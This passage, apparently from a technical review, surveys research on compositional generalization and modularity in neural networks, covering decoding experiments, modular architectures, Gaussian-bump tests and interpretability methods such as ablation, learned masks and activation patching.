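| Plain list | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Rotated list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Sentence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Scrambled by a network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 82% |
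| Shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 | not tried | not tried | not tried |

The result is most striking for tasks described by examples. A linear decoder scored −0.23 when applied to the examples, which is worse than guessing the average, and 0.90 when applied to the hidden layer. The network had computed which task modules were in use and encoded them in a much simpler form than the examples did.

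In networks that generalized poorly, the task modules were also harder to decode from the hidden layers. When the task is described with the plain list, its modules are always easy to read from the input, but the deeper layers of the networks that failed lost this information. So describing the parts of a task separately doesn't guarantee that the network will keep them separate or generalize.

The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern in four image generators. They asked for combinations such as a panda with melon for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt, and used another AI model to judge the pictures. The generators tended to do better on kinds of request whose parts a decoder could recover more accurately from their hidden activity. Across 27 kinds of request, decoding accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This doesn't establish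 that better encoding caused better pictures, because some kinds of request may be harder both to encode and to draw.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove a theorem about decoding the task from its description, rather than from the hidden layers. If a network is right more than 99% of the time, and any two tasks have the same answer on fewer than 80% of inputs, then some decoder can identify the task from its description at least 90% of the time. This is because the network would treat two tasks with the same description identically, so it couldn't do well on both.

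The theorem doesn't imply that the decoder is linear, or that the information is still present after the input layer. The arrow network from the dial example satisfies the theorem because its inputs identify the goal and the shift, but no decoder can recover the goal from its summed arrow. In experiments, trained networks did encode task modules linearly in their hidden layers, but other networks might generalize without doing so.

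The decoding results are good evidence of something close to a factored representation. Because the decoder worked on combinations it wasn't fitted on, each task module must be encoded in much the same way whatever it is combined with. But to show that these decodable parts are modules, an experimenter would have to change the hidden activity along the direction for one preference and check that the agent's choices change to match in every layout of the grid world. Redhardt and colleagues didn't run such a test. The decoded parts also all belong to the goal, so the results don't show whether the network keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of how the grid works.

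### More data or more combinations

Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks the parts of each task as an input. A network given only pictures has to learn to recognize the parts, which seems to require a more varied set of combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network to identify two properties of a picture, such as color and shape. Each property had *n* possible values, and each value appeared in training with *k* values of the other property. The dial's grid has the same form, with *n* = 5 and *k* = 4.

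With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, which leaves one new partner for each value, networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Accuracy dropped by about 78% for some tasks, such as recognizing colored digits, but much less for others, such as recognizing a figure's orientation, where it dropped by only 3% in one dataset. The networks generalized better when the researchers used more values or more combinations while keeping the number of pictures fixed.

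Adding more pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. Even with up to four times as many pictures, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. But this was a very hard test, because with *n* = 3 and *k* = 1 the training combinations were disconnected, in the sense used above. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of red squares will teach a network whether "red" refers to the color or the shape. The experiment shows that more data can't make up for missing combinations, but not that more data is useless when the combinations are adequate.

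Uselis and colleagues also measured how the networks' internal codes changed as the share of combinations in training increased. They describe three phases:

- Below about 10% of combinations, the networks relied on misleading features. Even a separately trained decoder had trouble recovering the two properties, and performance on new combinations was at chance.
- Between about 25% and 75%, a decoder could recover both properties perfectly, but the networks named them correctly in only 60% to 80% of new combinations.
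- Above about 75%, the code became close to a sum of one vector for each property, with the vectors for different properties nearly at right angles. Accuracy on new combinations passed 90% in most datasets.

The apparent conflict between the middle phase and the finding that decodability goes with generalization probably comes from how the decoders were fitted. Uselis and colleagues fitted theirs on all combinations, including those held out from the network's training. Their decoder could therefore learn where each combination was, even if the code had no consistent pattern. Redhardt and colleagues fitted theirs only on training combinations, so it could succeed only if the pattern carried over to new ones. Success with the second kind of decoder is much stronger evidence of a factored code.

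Uselis and colleagues also prove that if a code is already additive and its vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that handles all the rest. With ten colors and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. In their experiments, learning the code itself required most of the combinations. Large pretrained image models were in between. After only two combinations per value, they could often recognize some properties in new combinations, but not others.

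The 75% of combinations that these networks needed isn't comparable to the 1% that was enough for Redhardt and colleagues, who held out the other 99%. With 6 task modules chosen from 32, 1% of the combinations is still about 9,000, and each task module appears in about 1,700 of them. With ten colors and ten shapes, training on 75% of the combinations pairs each color with only seven or eight shapes.

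### Whether wide coverage makes the test too easy

One could object that if a network has to be trained on each part in many combinations, the "new" combinations may not really be new. They may be so close to the training examples that the network only has to interpolate, or fill in a value between ones it was trained on.

This can't be the whole explanation for the dial. An additive model trained on 80% of the grid still gets the whole diagonal wrong, because the nearest training pairings all map to other buttons.

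The share of combinations a network must be trained on can also shrink as the family of tasks grows. Redhardt and colleagues' definition of compositional generalization requires the number of training tasks to grow much more slowly than the number of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. Generalizing from a small and shrinking share of the tasks is very different from filling a few gaps in a nearly complete table.

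A newer study shows that a network can train on most combinations and still fail completely on the rest. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. In one experiment, each of the six functions replaced every letter with another according to a random table. The transformers trained on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length and applied them accurately even to new strings. When they had to give the final answer directly, their accuracy on the remaining sequences was exactly zero, even for sequences of two functions.

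But the same study also found that new combinations can be less new than they look, because different sequences can amount to the same function. For example, sorting a string and then doing nothing is the same as doing nothing and then sorting it. When the researchers added a function that does nothing, the transformers' accuracy on new sequences became nearly perfect. In another experiment, with functions such as sorting and extracting vowels, they counted two sequences as matching if both gave the same answer for at least 1% of strings. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence matched a training sequence, and 70% when all of them did.

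This kind of matching can't fully explain the results of Redhardt and colleagues, because their definition excludes families in which two different combinations produce exactly the same task. But new tasks could still partly match old ones. In the grid world, two sets of preferences could favor the same action in most layouts, and some of the 92% accuracy may come from this overlap. A stricter test would score only the layouts where the new task's best action differs from that of every similar training task.

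The transformers did far better when Pruthi and colleagues trained them to write out the result of each function before applying the next, and were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length. Writing out the steps lets the network handle one function at a time, so it divides the work over time even if no part of it specializes in one function. Accuracy still fell steadily as functions appeared more often in positions that had been rare in training.

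The objection is correct that success depends on coverage, but coverage does not guarantee success. If it did, the case for internal modules would be even weaker, because a network can interpolate without having separate parts.

### Larger language models

Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect of matching sequences in Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They also trained Llama 3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when training included other programs that did the same thing as the test programs, and only slightly otherwise. The pattern held when they replaced the functions' names with random strings, so the model wasn't just associating names with answers. But real programs differ in many ways at once, and the researchers don't claim that matching is the only cause.

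Both models are small by 2026 standards, so these results don't settle whether the strongest models fail in the same way. Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which a performance gap between familiar and new combinations persisted as language models grew. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that even state-of-the-art language models can't generalize compositionally. That claim is too broad, because transformers do generalize to new combinations in controlled experiments when their training is varied enough. Researchers usually can't check which combinations a commercial language model was trained on, so its successes and failures are less informative than those of a small network trained from scratch.

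## Experiments with networks built or selected to be modular

Plain networks sometimes succeed on new combinations, so how strongly success suggests modules depends on how much more often modular networks succeed. Researchers have studied this by building separate modules into networks before training. These modules help a great deal when someone has divided and connected them to suit the task, but much less when the division has to be learned during training.

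### How the modules are connected

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, gave networks pictures of five scattered letters and digits and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an A is left of a B. Both named characters were always in the picture, so a network couldn't answer by checking whether they were there. The 36 characters and four relations make 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first-named character appeared in training with only one second-named character, so the networks trained on 144 questions and were tested on the other 4,896.

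The modular networks had three modules. The first character's name controlled one module, the second character's name another, and the relation the third. In the tree layout, the first two modules processed the picture separately and passed their results to the third. In the chain layout, the first module processed the picture and passed its result to the second, which passed its result to the third.

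The tree made almost no errors on the hardest version, while the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain performed well when training covered every pair, so it could learn the task. It had as many modules as the tree, and the same words controlled them. The tree probably did better because its third module can learn to compare two positions without learning which characters are there. In the chain, the second module's input depends on what the first was set to find, so a new pair of characters produces an unfamiliar input.

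The researchers also tested designs without this division. One, FiLM, got about 35% of the questions wrong on the hardest version. Another, MAC, got 14% wrong on average, but only about 0.5% wrong in 3 of its 15 runs. In the successful runs, one part of the network consistently attended to the first character's name and another part to the second, so these networks seem to have learned a division of labor that their design did not impose.

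Next, the researchers let training choose between the tree and the chain. Each network started with some probability of using the tree, and training could raise or lower it. They tried two designs of module, called Residual and Find. These are the results on the hardest version:

| Initial probability of the tree | Residual: final probability | Residual: errors | Find: final probability | Find: errors |
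|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 32% | 0.00 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Networks that initially favored the chain kept it, because the chain also fits the training questions and training did not penalize layouts that fail on new pairs. A starting probability of 0.1 would be high for more complicated tasks, which have far more than two possible layouts.

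In the last experiment, the researchers fixed the tree layout and let each module learn which words to attend to. The average error was 27% on the hardest version, where each first-named character appeared with only one partner. With two partners, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, and with 18 partners all of them were.

On the hardest version, the networks that did well were mostly those whose modules attended to different characters. With two partners, many networks did well even though their modules' attention was still fairly blurred. Among these networks, success was therefore good evidence of specialization after very sparse training, but much weaker evidence when training covered slightly more of the grid. The dial agent trains with four of the five possible partners for every goal.

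### Idle modules and shared jobs

A network can have the right number of modules and use them badly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how often this happens. In their simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label. The label picks a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the two numbers. The researchers gave the modular networks one module per rule and compared four types of network:

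- Monolithic: one network receives the numbers and the label.
- Modular: every module produces an answer and a confidence, and the output is the average of the answers weighted by confidence. Training has to work out which module handles which rule.
- Modular-op: the same, except that the confidences can depend only on the label.
- GT-Modular (for "ground truth"): the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

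They distinguish two ways in which the division of labor can go wrong. Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing. For *R* equally common rules and *R* modules, one measure of collapse is

1 − *R* × (the share of the work done by the least-used module),

which is 0 if the modules share the work equally and 1 if some module is idle. Poor specialization means that modules don't match up with rules. The researchers measured this in several ways, including how much you learn about the rule from knowing which module is active.

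Suppose there are four rules. Module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, module 3 does nothing, and module 4 handles rules 3 and 4. The collapse score is 1, the worst possible. The module's identity provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the specialization score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, where 0 is perfect. If the network instead picked a module at random for every input, the collapse score would be 0 but the specialization score would be 1, so a network needs low scores on both.

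The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Networks with assigned modules usually performed best. Networks that had to learn the division did better than monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew, even though good specialization helped most when there were many rules. Selecting the active modules based only on the label reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

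More data would probably not have helped, because the networks saw new examples at every step of training. The experiments show that ordinary training often fails to divide the work properly, and that a proper division improves performance. But they tested generalization only with a wider range of input numbers or with sequences of a different length, so they don't measure how much a proper division helps with new combinations of familiar parts.

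Modules that exchange information are under even less pressure to specialize. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, two modules of 25 neurons each received a separate handwritten digit. One output had to give the first digit if their sum was odd and the second if it was even. Another output had to give the remaining digit. A tidy solution is for each module to recognize its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

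The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which can't exceed 0.5 for two modules. If *p* is 10%, about 62 of the 625 possible connections are present in each direction, and *Q* is 0.41. The researchers regard this as very modular, but the modules' functions still overlapped heavily. They found the same thing whether they trained a separate reader to recover each digit from a module, removed a module to see which digit the network could no longer recognize, or checked how a module's activity changed with each digit. Specialization rose sharply only when very few connections were left.

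When both modules received both digits, they specialized only if each was too small to recognize both. The digits also had to vary independently. If they usually matched, one digit largely predicted the other, and the modules didn't specialize. An agent that has mostly pursued certain goals in certain environments might likewise face little pressure to handle goals and environments separately.

Specialization also changed from moment to moment, and in densely connected networks it dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information. An experimenter could therefore judge such a network modular or not modular depending on whether they intervened just before or just after the exchange.

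### Separating rules from memorization

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* works out exactly how one kind of plain network falls short. For example, eight objects could cover every combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colors, with each feature written as −1 or +1. The network receives an object's three features and a tag unique to that object. Some of its outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to the object. The network can produce the outputs that depend only on the features by using the features, the tags, or a mixture of both.

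A network that uses only the features can learn the rule from any three objects whose features don't repeat the same information, and can then handle all eight. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A network that uses only the tags has to train on all eight. The paper calls a network systematic if the tags don't affect the outputs that depend on features, and the features don't affect the outputs unique to each object.

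The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear units, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x* for an input *x*. It learns patterns that link a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs. If training starts from small weights, the strength of each pattern after time *t* is

π(*t*) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λ*t*/τ)).

Here λ measures how strongly the pattern's inputs and outputs vary together in the data, δ measures how much its inputs vary, π₀ is its initial strength, and τ sets the time scale. Each pattern's strength starts near zero, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at λ/δ. Patterns with a larger λ rise sooner.

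The difficulty is that features and tags are correlated. For instance, a large object always has one of four tags, so the pattern that links size to an output also links those tags to it, and the network can't learn one link without the other. The paper proves that a fully connected network of this kind never becomes systematic, for any mixture of features and tags in the family of datasets it studies.

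The resulting error can be modest. If each object has one tag of strength 1 and the network trains on all eight objects, the features supply 8/9 of the output for size and the tag supplies 1/9. If the network trains on only seven objects, the eighth object's tag has no learned effect, and the network's answer for that object is 5/6 of the right value, or about 0.83 when the right value is 1. Lippl and Stachenfeld described this effect as a memorization leak. The network still gets the new object right if the experimenter checks only whether the answer is positive or negative.

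Dividing the network helps only if the division is exact. If the two kinds of output have separate hidden layers but each layer receives both kinds of input, the tags still influence the outputs that should depend on features. The network becomes systematic when one module links features to the outputs that depend on them and a separate module links tags to the object-specific outputs. The problem returns if even some of the object-specific outputs are grouped with the outputs that depend on features.

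However, the module that succeeds handles size, shape and color together. The important division is between a general rule and memorized exceptions, and the theorem doesn't require a module for each factor. On a goal–environment grid, it would be a reason to separate both the goal and the environment from anything that identifies a particular pairing, but not to separate the goal from the environment.

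The same goes for the paper's experiment with nonlinear networks. The input was three handwritten digits in a row, forming a number from 0 to 999. Thirty outputs identified each digit separately, and another thousand identified the whole number. A network with separate streams for the two sets of outputs learned to recognize the digits in new numbers with almost no error. A network with one shared stream did much worse on the same digits. But the successful stream processed all three digits, so this isn't evidence that each digit needs its own module.

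Redhardt and colleagues later found that plain networks do well at scale. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their networks had nonlinear units and received no unique tag for each task that they could use to memorize the answer. The standard of success was also looser, since under the theorem's definition even a slight dependence on tags is a failure.

### Two tests with a Gaussian bump

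Two studies from 2025 used a Gaussian bump, a smooth hill that falls away from its center. In Liang, Qian and colleagues' *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025), a network received a horizontal and a vertical coordinate and had to draw the bump, which looks like a blurry dot, at that position. Separate input units carried the two coordinates, so the input was fully factored. No training image had a dot in the central region. Every coordinate in that region had appeared in training, but the combinations were new.

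Standard image networks failed in the central region, and fully connected networks had similar trouble. They often drew several dots instead of one. Liang and colleagues found that the networks were overlaying memorized images that shared one coordinate with the new position. The two coordinates also became more mixed from layer to layer. Similarly, the deeper layers of Redhardt and colleagues' unsuccessful networks lost information about the task modules.

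Liang and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to change the network so that an initial layer turned each coordinate into a two-dimensional pattern, with a penalty that favored simple patterns, such as bands across the picture. Networks trained without the penalty fit the training images best and did worst in the central region.

The second remedy changed only the training data, adding pictures of complete horizontal and vertical stripes, each of which shows one coordinate by itself. A network trained only on stripes drew crossing stripes at new positions in the central region. When training also included a few dots from outside that region, the network learned to draw a dot where the stripes would cross. A picture *N* pixels wide needs only 2*N* stripes, while the number of dots required without stripes grew roughly as *N*³. An ordinary network could therefore generalize without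 built-in modules when its training data showed each coordinate separately.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used a task whose answer is a single number, the height of the bump at a given point:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/(2σ²)), with σ = ½.

Qian and colleagues trained the networks on points whose coordinates had the same sign and tested them on points whose coordinates had opposite signs. The modular network, which processed *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately before combining the results, was nearly as accurate on the new points as on the familiar ones. A fully connected network was much less accurate on the new points, and so was a network that had a similar narrow layer but mixed the coordinates before that layer. The researchers also found that each module in the modular network had learned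 to square its input, apart from a change of scale and an added constant.

The two studies are more consistent than their results make them seem. The fully connected network in the second study also received its coordinates through separate inputs, and it failed as the image networks had. The improvement came from restricting what the next layers could mix. The second study's restriction also suited the task exactly, because the height of the bump depends on the sum of a function of *x*₁ and a function of *x*₂.

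Even so, two or three of the 20 modular networks in one comparison found a different solution. In its simplest form, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.5 becomes −0.25. The rest of the network adds the two results and ignores the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.5 and the network gives the correct height, 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5), the total is 0 and the network gives a height of 1, but the correct height is still 0.37. This solution fits every training point, and its modules are perfectly separate.

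The training was again disconnected. Positive values of *x*₁ never occurred with negative values of *x*₂, so the data didn't determine how a module's outputs for positive and negative inputs should relate. Most networks happened to learn the right relation anyway. Qian and colleagues left out the five best and five worst of the 20 runs when they averaged the errors in this comparison, so the averages don't reflect the failures.

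The dial shows another limit. Suppose an agent has one module that passes on the goal, another that passes on the shift, and a connection that adds them. A final component must then learn which button goes with each total. Three of the five held-out pairings (1 with 1, 2 with 2, and 3 with 3) have totals that also came up in training. For example, goal 2 with shift 2 gives 4, as does goal 1 with shift 3. The agent can therefore use the buttons it learned for those totals. But only goal 0 with shift 0 gives a total of 0, and only goal 4 with shift 4 gives 8, so training doesn't determine which button the agent will press for these two pairings, even with the modules and addition built in.

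Building modules into a network doesn't even determine where it does each job. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues trained a network with four modules, followed by shared layers, to learn four separate functions. When the modules were only one layer deep, the shared layers did part of the computation. Modules of two or more layers generally learned the functions themselves, however deep the shared layers were.

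### The cost of finding the right division

Modular networks can need far less data than plain ones if their modules divide the task correctly. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* compares how many examples each kind of network needs as the number of input dimensions grows. In its theoretical model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially for a plain network but doesn't depend on the number of dimensions for a suitable modular one.

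Suppose a learner needs about ten examples to cover one input. Covering every combination of three inputs then takes about 1,000 examples, and six inputs take about a million. But if the task consists of six separate functions, each with its own input and output, a learner built to treat them separately could need only about ten. Each example includes a value for all six inputs, so the learner can use the same ten examples for every function.

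The theory makes strong assumptions. It treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights, as in the kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied. It also assumes that each module receives only a few directions of the input, that the network adds up the modules' outputs, and that the task has the same form. When the researchers trained real networks to fit sums of sine waves, the model for plain networks matched the main trends but underestimated the errors of networks trained on little data.

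Adding the modules' outputs also limits which tasks would benefit. The modules have to fit the way the factors combine as well as the factors themselves. If one module scored the buttons by the goal, another scored them by the shift, and the network added the scores, it would fail on the dial for the same reason that an additive kernel model does.

The paper states that a modular design is often not enough in practice, and proposes a learning rule that first aligns the modules with the parts of the task. It reports that the rule improved generalization on sums of sine waves and on a task that combines several images, including on unfamiliar kinds of input.

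Qian and colleagues tried to get modules to form in a fully connected network, using four separate functions again. Their method comes from the observation that real neurons are noisier when they are more active. When they added noise of this kind during training, the network's connections sorted themselves into four groups, one for each function. Noise that didn't depend on activity had no such effect. They then replaced the noise with a penalty, which for each connection multiplies the square of its weight *W* by the square of the activity *h* that feeds into it:

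penalty = Σ *W*²*h*².

Ordinary weight decay penalizes only the sum of squared weights, *W*². That sum stays the same if the network rotates the code in a hidden layer, so a code that mixes the four functions is penalized no more than one that separates them. The new penalty depends on individual neurons' activity, so mixing can make it larger. The network formed modules with the new penalty, though ReLU-like units worked much better than units whose activity levels off.

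But the network needed exponentially more data to find the modules as the number of functions grew. To learn that output 1 doesn't depend on input 2, a flexible network has to compare training points that lie close together. Suppose "close" means within a range Δ along each input, and each input covers a range *L*. With *D* inputs, the number of training points required is roughly

*N* ≈ β*D*(*L*/Δ)^*D*,

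where β allows for imprecise estimates. If Δ is a fifth of *L*, this is 50β for two inputs and 2,500β for four. So the network can avoid the exponential cost only if it starts with the right division, or at least with a strong hint about it.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied a network given such a hint. It stores a set of learned weight matrices. For each task, it adds them together in different proportions and uses the sum as the weights of a smaller network. The tasks are themselves built by combining modules in this way. The researchers proved that if such a network fits the training tasks perfectly, has the right size, and trains on a connected set of combinations that covers every task module, it will handle all other combinations. The training set doesn't need to contain an exponential number of combinations.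 Unlike Qian and colleagues' network, this one didn't have to discover that the tasks were modular, only which modules they used.

Under the theorem, the network recovers the task modules "up to linear transformation", so each of its parts may be a mixture of the true modules. Suppose the true task modules are A and B. The network might learn A + B as its first part and A − B as its second. Half the sum of the two parts is A and half their difference is B, so the network can still produce any combination it needs. But if an engineer changes only the first part, she changes the network's version of both A and B. To correct A without affecting B, she has to work out the transformation and change both parts together. Even if a network has built-in modules and generalizes perfectly, each of those modules may do more than one job.

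### Goals that change but share subproblems

An older line of work suggests that modules can form by themselves if goals keep changing in the right way. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of circuits made of logic gates. Each circuit had four inputs, and one of its goals was to compute

(*X* XOR *Y*) AND (*Z* XOR *W*).

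With this goal fixed, evolution found circuits that worked but weren't very modular. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a version with OR in place of AND. They call these modularly varying goals, because the goals change while their subproblems, here the two XORs, stay the same. The circuits became modular, with a part for each XOR and another part to combine the results. They could adapt to each switch within a few generations, since only the combining part had to change. Small neural networks that recognized patterns gave similar results.

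This resembles an agent with a replaceable goal and permanent knowledge. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) doubted it as a general explanation, questioning how often natural environments change in this way. They showed that modular networks can evolve under a fixed goal if connections are costly. But *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which connection costs alone did not produce clear modules and the researchers had to add other pressures. The noise in Qian and colleagues' experiments is another possible cause of modularity, and it also works with a fixed task.

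The 2005 result may also not apply to trained agents, because Kashtan and Alon's circuits did not receive the goal as an input. When the goal changed, the circuit itself had to change, so evolution favored circuits that needed only small changes. A goal-conditioned policy handles a new goal with the same weights. An agent trained on many goals at once therefore gains nothing from being easy to rewire, although training that repeatedly changed the goal without giving it to the agent as an input might favor networks that are.

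## Tests for modules inside trained networks

Tests of compositional generalization usually measure only a network's outputs, which don't reveal its internal mechanism, as Kumon and Yanaka (2025) note in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. To look for modules, a researcher can read information out of a network, damage it, search it for a smaller network that does one job, or copy activity from one run into another. Each method can also indicate modules that don't exist.

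### Reading and damaging

Decoding is the weakest test, because a network may not use the information that a reader recovers from it. Even an untrained dial agent may pass. Its goal and shift enter through separate units, and random weights usually preserve both. When they do, a reader can recover the goal perfectly from a network that has learned nothing. The control is to train the same kind of reader on an untrained network of the same design and count only the trained network's improvement over that baseline.

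Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher removes some units or weights, typically by setting them to zero, and checks which tasks the network does worse on. Suppose a network can add and multiply, and removing one group of units lowers its accuracy at multiplication from 99% to 60% but leaves addition at 99%. The group might be a multiplication module, or multiplication might be more fragile than addition, so that removing any group of that size would have the same effect.

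One control is to remove random groups of the same size. Another is to look for a second group whose removal harms addition but not multiplication, which would complete a double dissociation. If multiplication were just more fragile, any damage that harmed addition would harm multiplication too.

Ablation can also miss modules. If the network has a spare copy of a part, removing one copy may change nothing.

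### Learned masks

With ablation, the researcher has to guess which part to remove. A learned mask finds a candidate automatically. In the version developed by Csordás and colleagues in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, the researchers first train a network on all its jobs and freeze its weights. They then give each weight an adjustable number *lᵢ*, and the mask keeps that weight with probability

σ(*lᵢ*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*lᵢ*)),

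which starts at 0.9. Next, they run the masked network on one job only, such as addition, and adjust these numbers to minimize

error on that job + α Σ*lᵢ*,

where α sets the price of keeping weights. Weights that the job doesn't need drift toward removal. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. It can't rescale a weight, because that could change what the network computes.

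However, choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. A network with only 100 weights has about 10³⁰ possible masks, and earlier studies found masks that make networks with random weights perform surprisingly well. Choosing a mask can therefore create a circuit that the network never used.

One control is to run the same search on an untrained network. Another is to invert the mask, which removes the selected weights and keeps the rest. If the full network used those weights for addition, removing them should leave it bad at addition but still good at other tasks.

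Csordás and colleagues also tried masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If a mask had created a new mechanism, the masked half should no longer work with the untouched half. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a very large network with its early layers masked, but accuracy fell only slightly in a smaller version of that network.

### Activation patching

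Activation patching copies the activity of one part of a network from one run into another. It is a stronger test because it can show what the part contributes, as well as whether the network depends on it.

Suppose the dial agent has goal 1 and shift 1, so it should press button 2. The experimenter copies some of its activity from a run with goal 3 and shift 2, where the right button is 0. The agent's next press depends on what the copied activity carries:

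| The copied activity carries | Button pressed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| The shift only | 3 |
| The goal only | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

If the experimenter had changed only the goal between the two runs, copying the whole hidden layer would have looked like a successful goal swap. Using runs that differ in both factors, and repeating the swap for many pairs, controls for this. In the arrow network, copying the summed arrow always produces the last result.

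A patch can also mislead by pushing the network into a state it never reaches on its own. The risk is greater if the experimenter uses training to find the direction to copy, since a flexible search may find one that works by accident. An untrained network is a useful control here too. Even a successful patch may fit rival explanations, as it did in the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched.

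### Two adders where one would do

Csordás and colleagues used their masks to test separately for specialization (different weights for different jobs) and reuse (the same weights whenever the same job comes up).

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). Both operations used the same input units for the numbers, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped most near the input and output and less in the hidden layers. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. This difference alone limits the overlap, because even if multiplication used every addition weight, only 26% of all the weights used would be shared.

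The researchers then instructed each masked network to perform the other operation. A feedforward network, which passes its input through successive layers, tended to perform the operation that its mask had selected anyway. An LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and keeps a running memory, tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been more entangled.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums. The LSTM could have done them one after the other. Instead, both networks learned addition twice. The intact networks were almost perfect, and their accuracy after losing some of their weights was:

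| Weights removed | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those selected for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those selected for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but the two parts do the same job and differ only in where their numbers come from. So a double dissociation shows that two parts are separable, not that the network has divided its work sensibly. An agent could similarly have one part for acting in mazes and another for acting in warehouses, each with its own copy of how to pursue every goal. To change how the agent pursues a goal, an engineer would have to edit both parts.

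Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks don't reuse parts because moving information is hard. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring *c* and *d* to the place where the adder receives *a* and *b*, in the same format. An ordinary layer uses the same weights to move information and to transform it, so doing one without the other is difficult.

The same thing happened when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks. Each task scrambled the pixels differently, so the network could have learned only a new first layer to undo the scrambling and reused all its later layers. But it shared less than 20% of its weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones.

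They also examined networks that could already carry out all the commands in SCAN. For one test, they trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other words appeared in combinations. If the network handled "twice" in the same way for every verb, the mask should have kept everything needed for "jump twice". But the masked network did much worse on the combinations with "jump" that were left out of the mask's training examples. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the output "jump". The network had apparently learned separate patterns for when to produce that output.

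These networks had trained on every kind of command, so their success shows that a network can learn a full set of combinations without reusable parts, but not that it can generalize to new combinations without them. Similar networks fail on SCAN when training leaves out the combinations they are tested on, as you would expect if reusable parts help with generalization.

### Subnetworks for single subroutines

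Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to look for the steps of a single task. In one task, a network sees four images and has to pick the odd one out. The other three each show a shape that is inside another and touching it. The network could check the two conditions separately or just learn what the right combination looks like.

The researchers trained a mask to find weights that check whether one shape is inside the other. They then tested it on two kinds of puzzle. The odd image breaks only the "inside" rule in the first kind and only the "touching" rule in the second. A subnetwork for "inside" should do better on the first kind, while the network without it should do better on the second.

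They used three pairs of visual rules, based on whether shapes were inside one another, whether the shapes touched and how many there were. They also tested two kinds of grammatical agreement, such as whether the subject and verb of a sentence are both singular. They trained two types of image network and a small version of BERT, a language model, usually three times per task. A third type of image network never learned the tasks well enough to be included.

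The subnetworks passed their half of the test in all 16 combinations of network type, task and rule, but removing them had a statistically significant selective effect in only 8. The masks alone would therefore have suggested much more modularity than the ablations support. For example, one type of image network seemed to use a small, separable part to check whether shapes touched, but its counting was more spread out.

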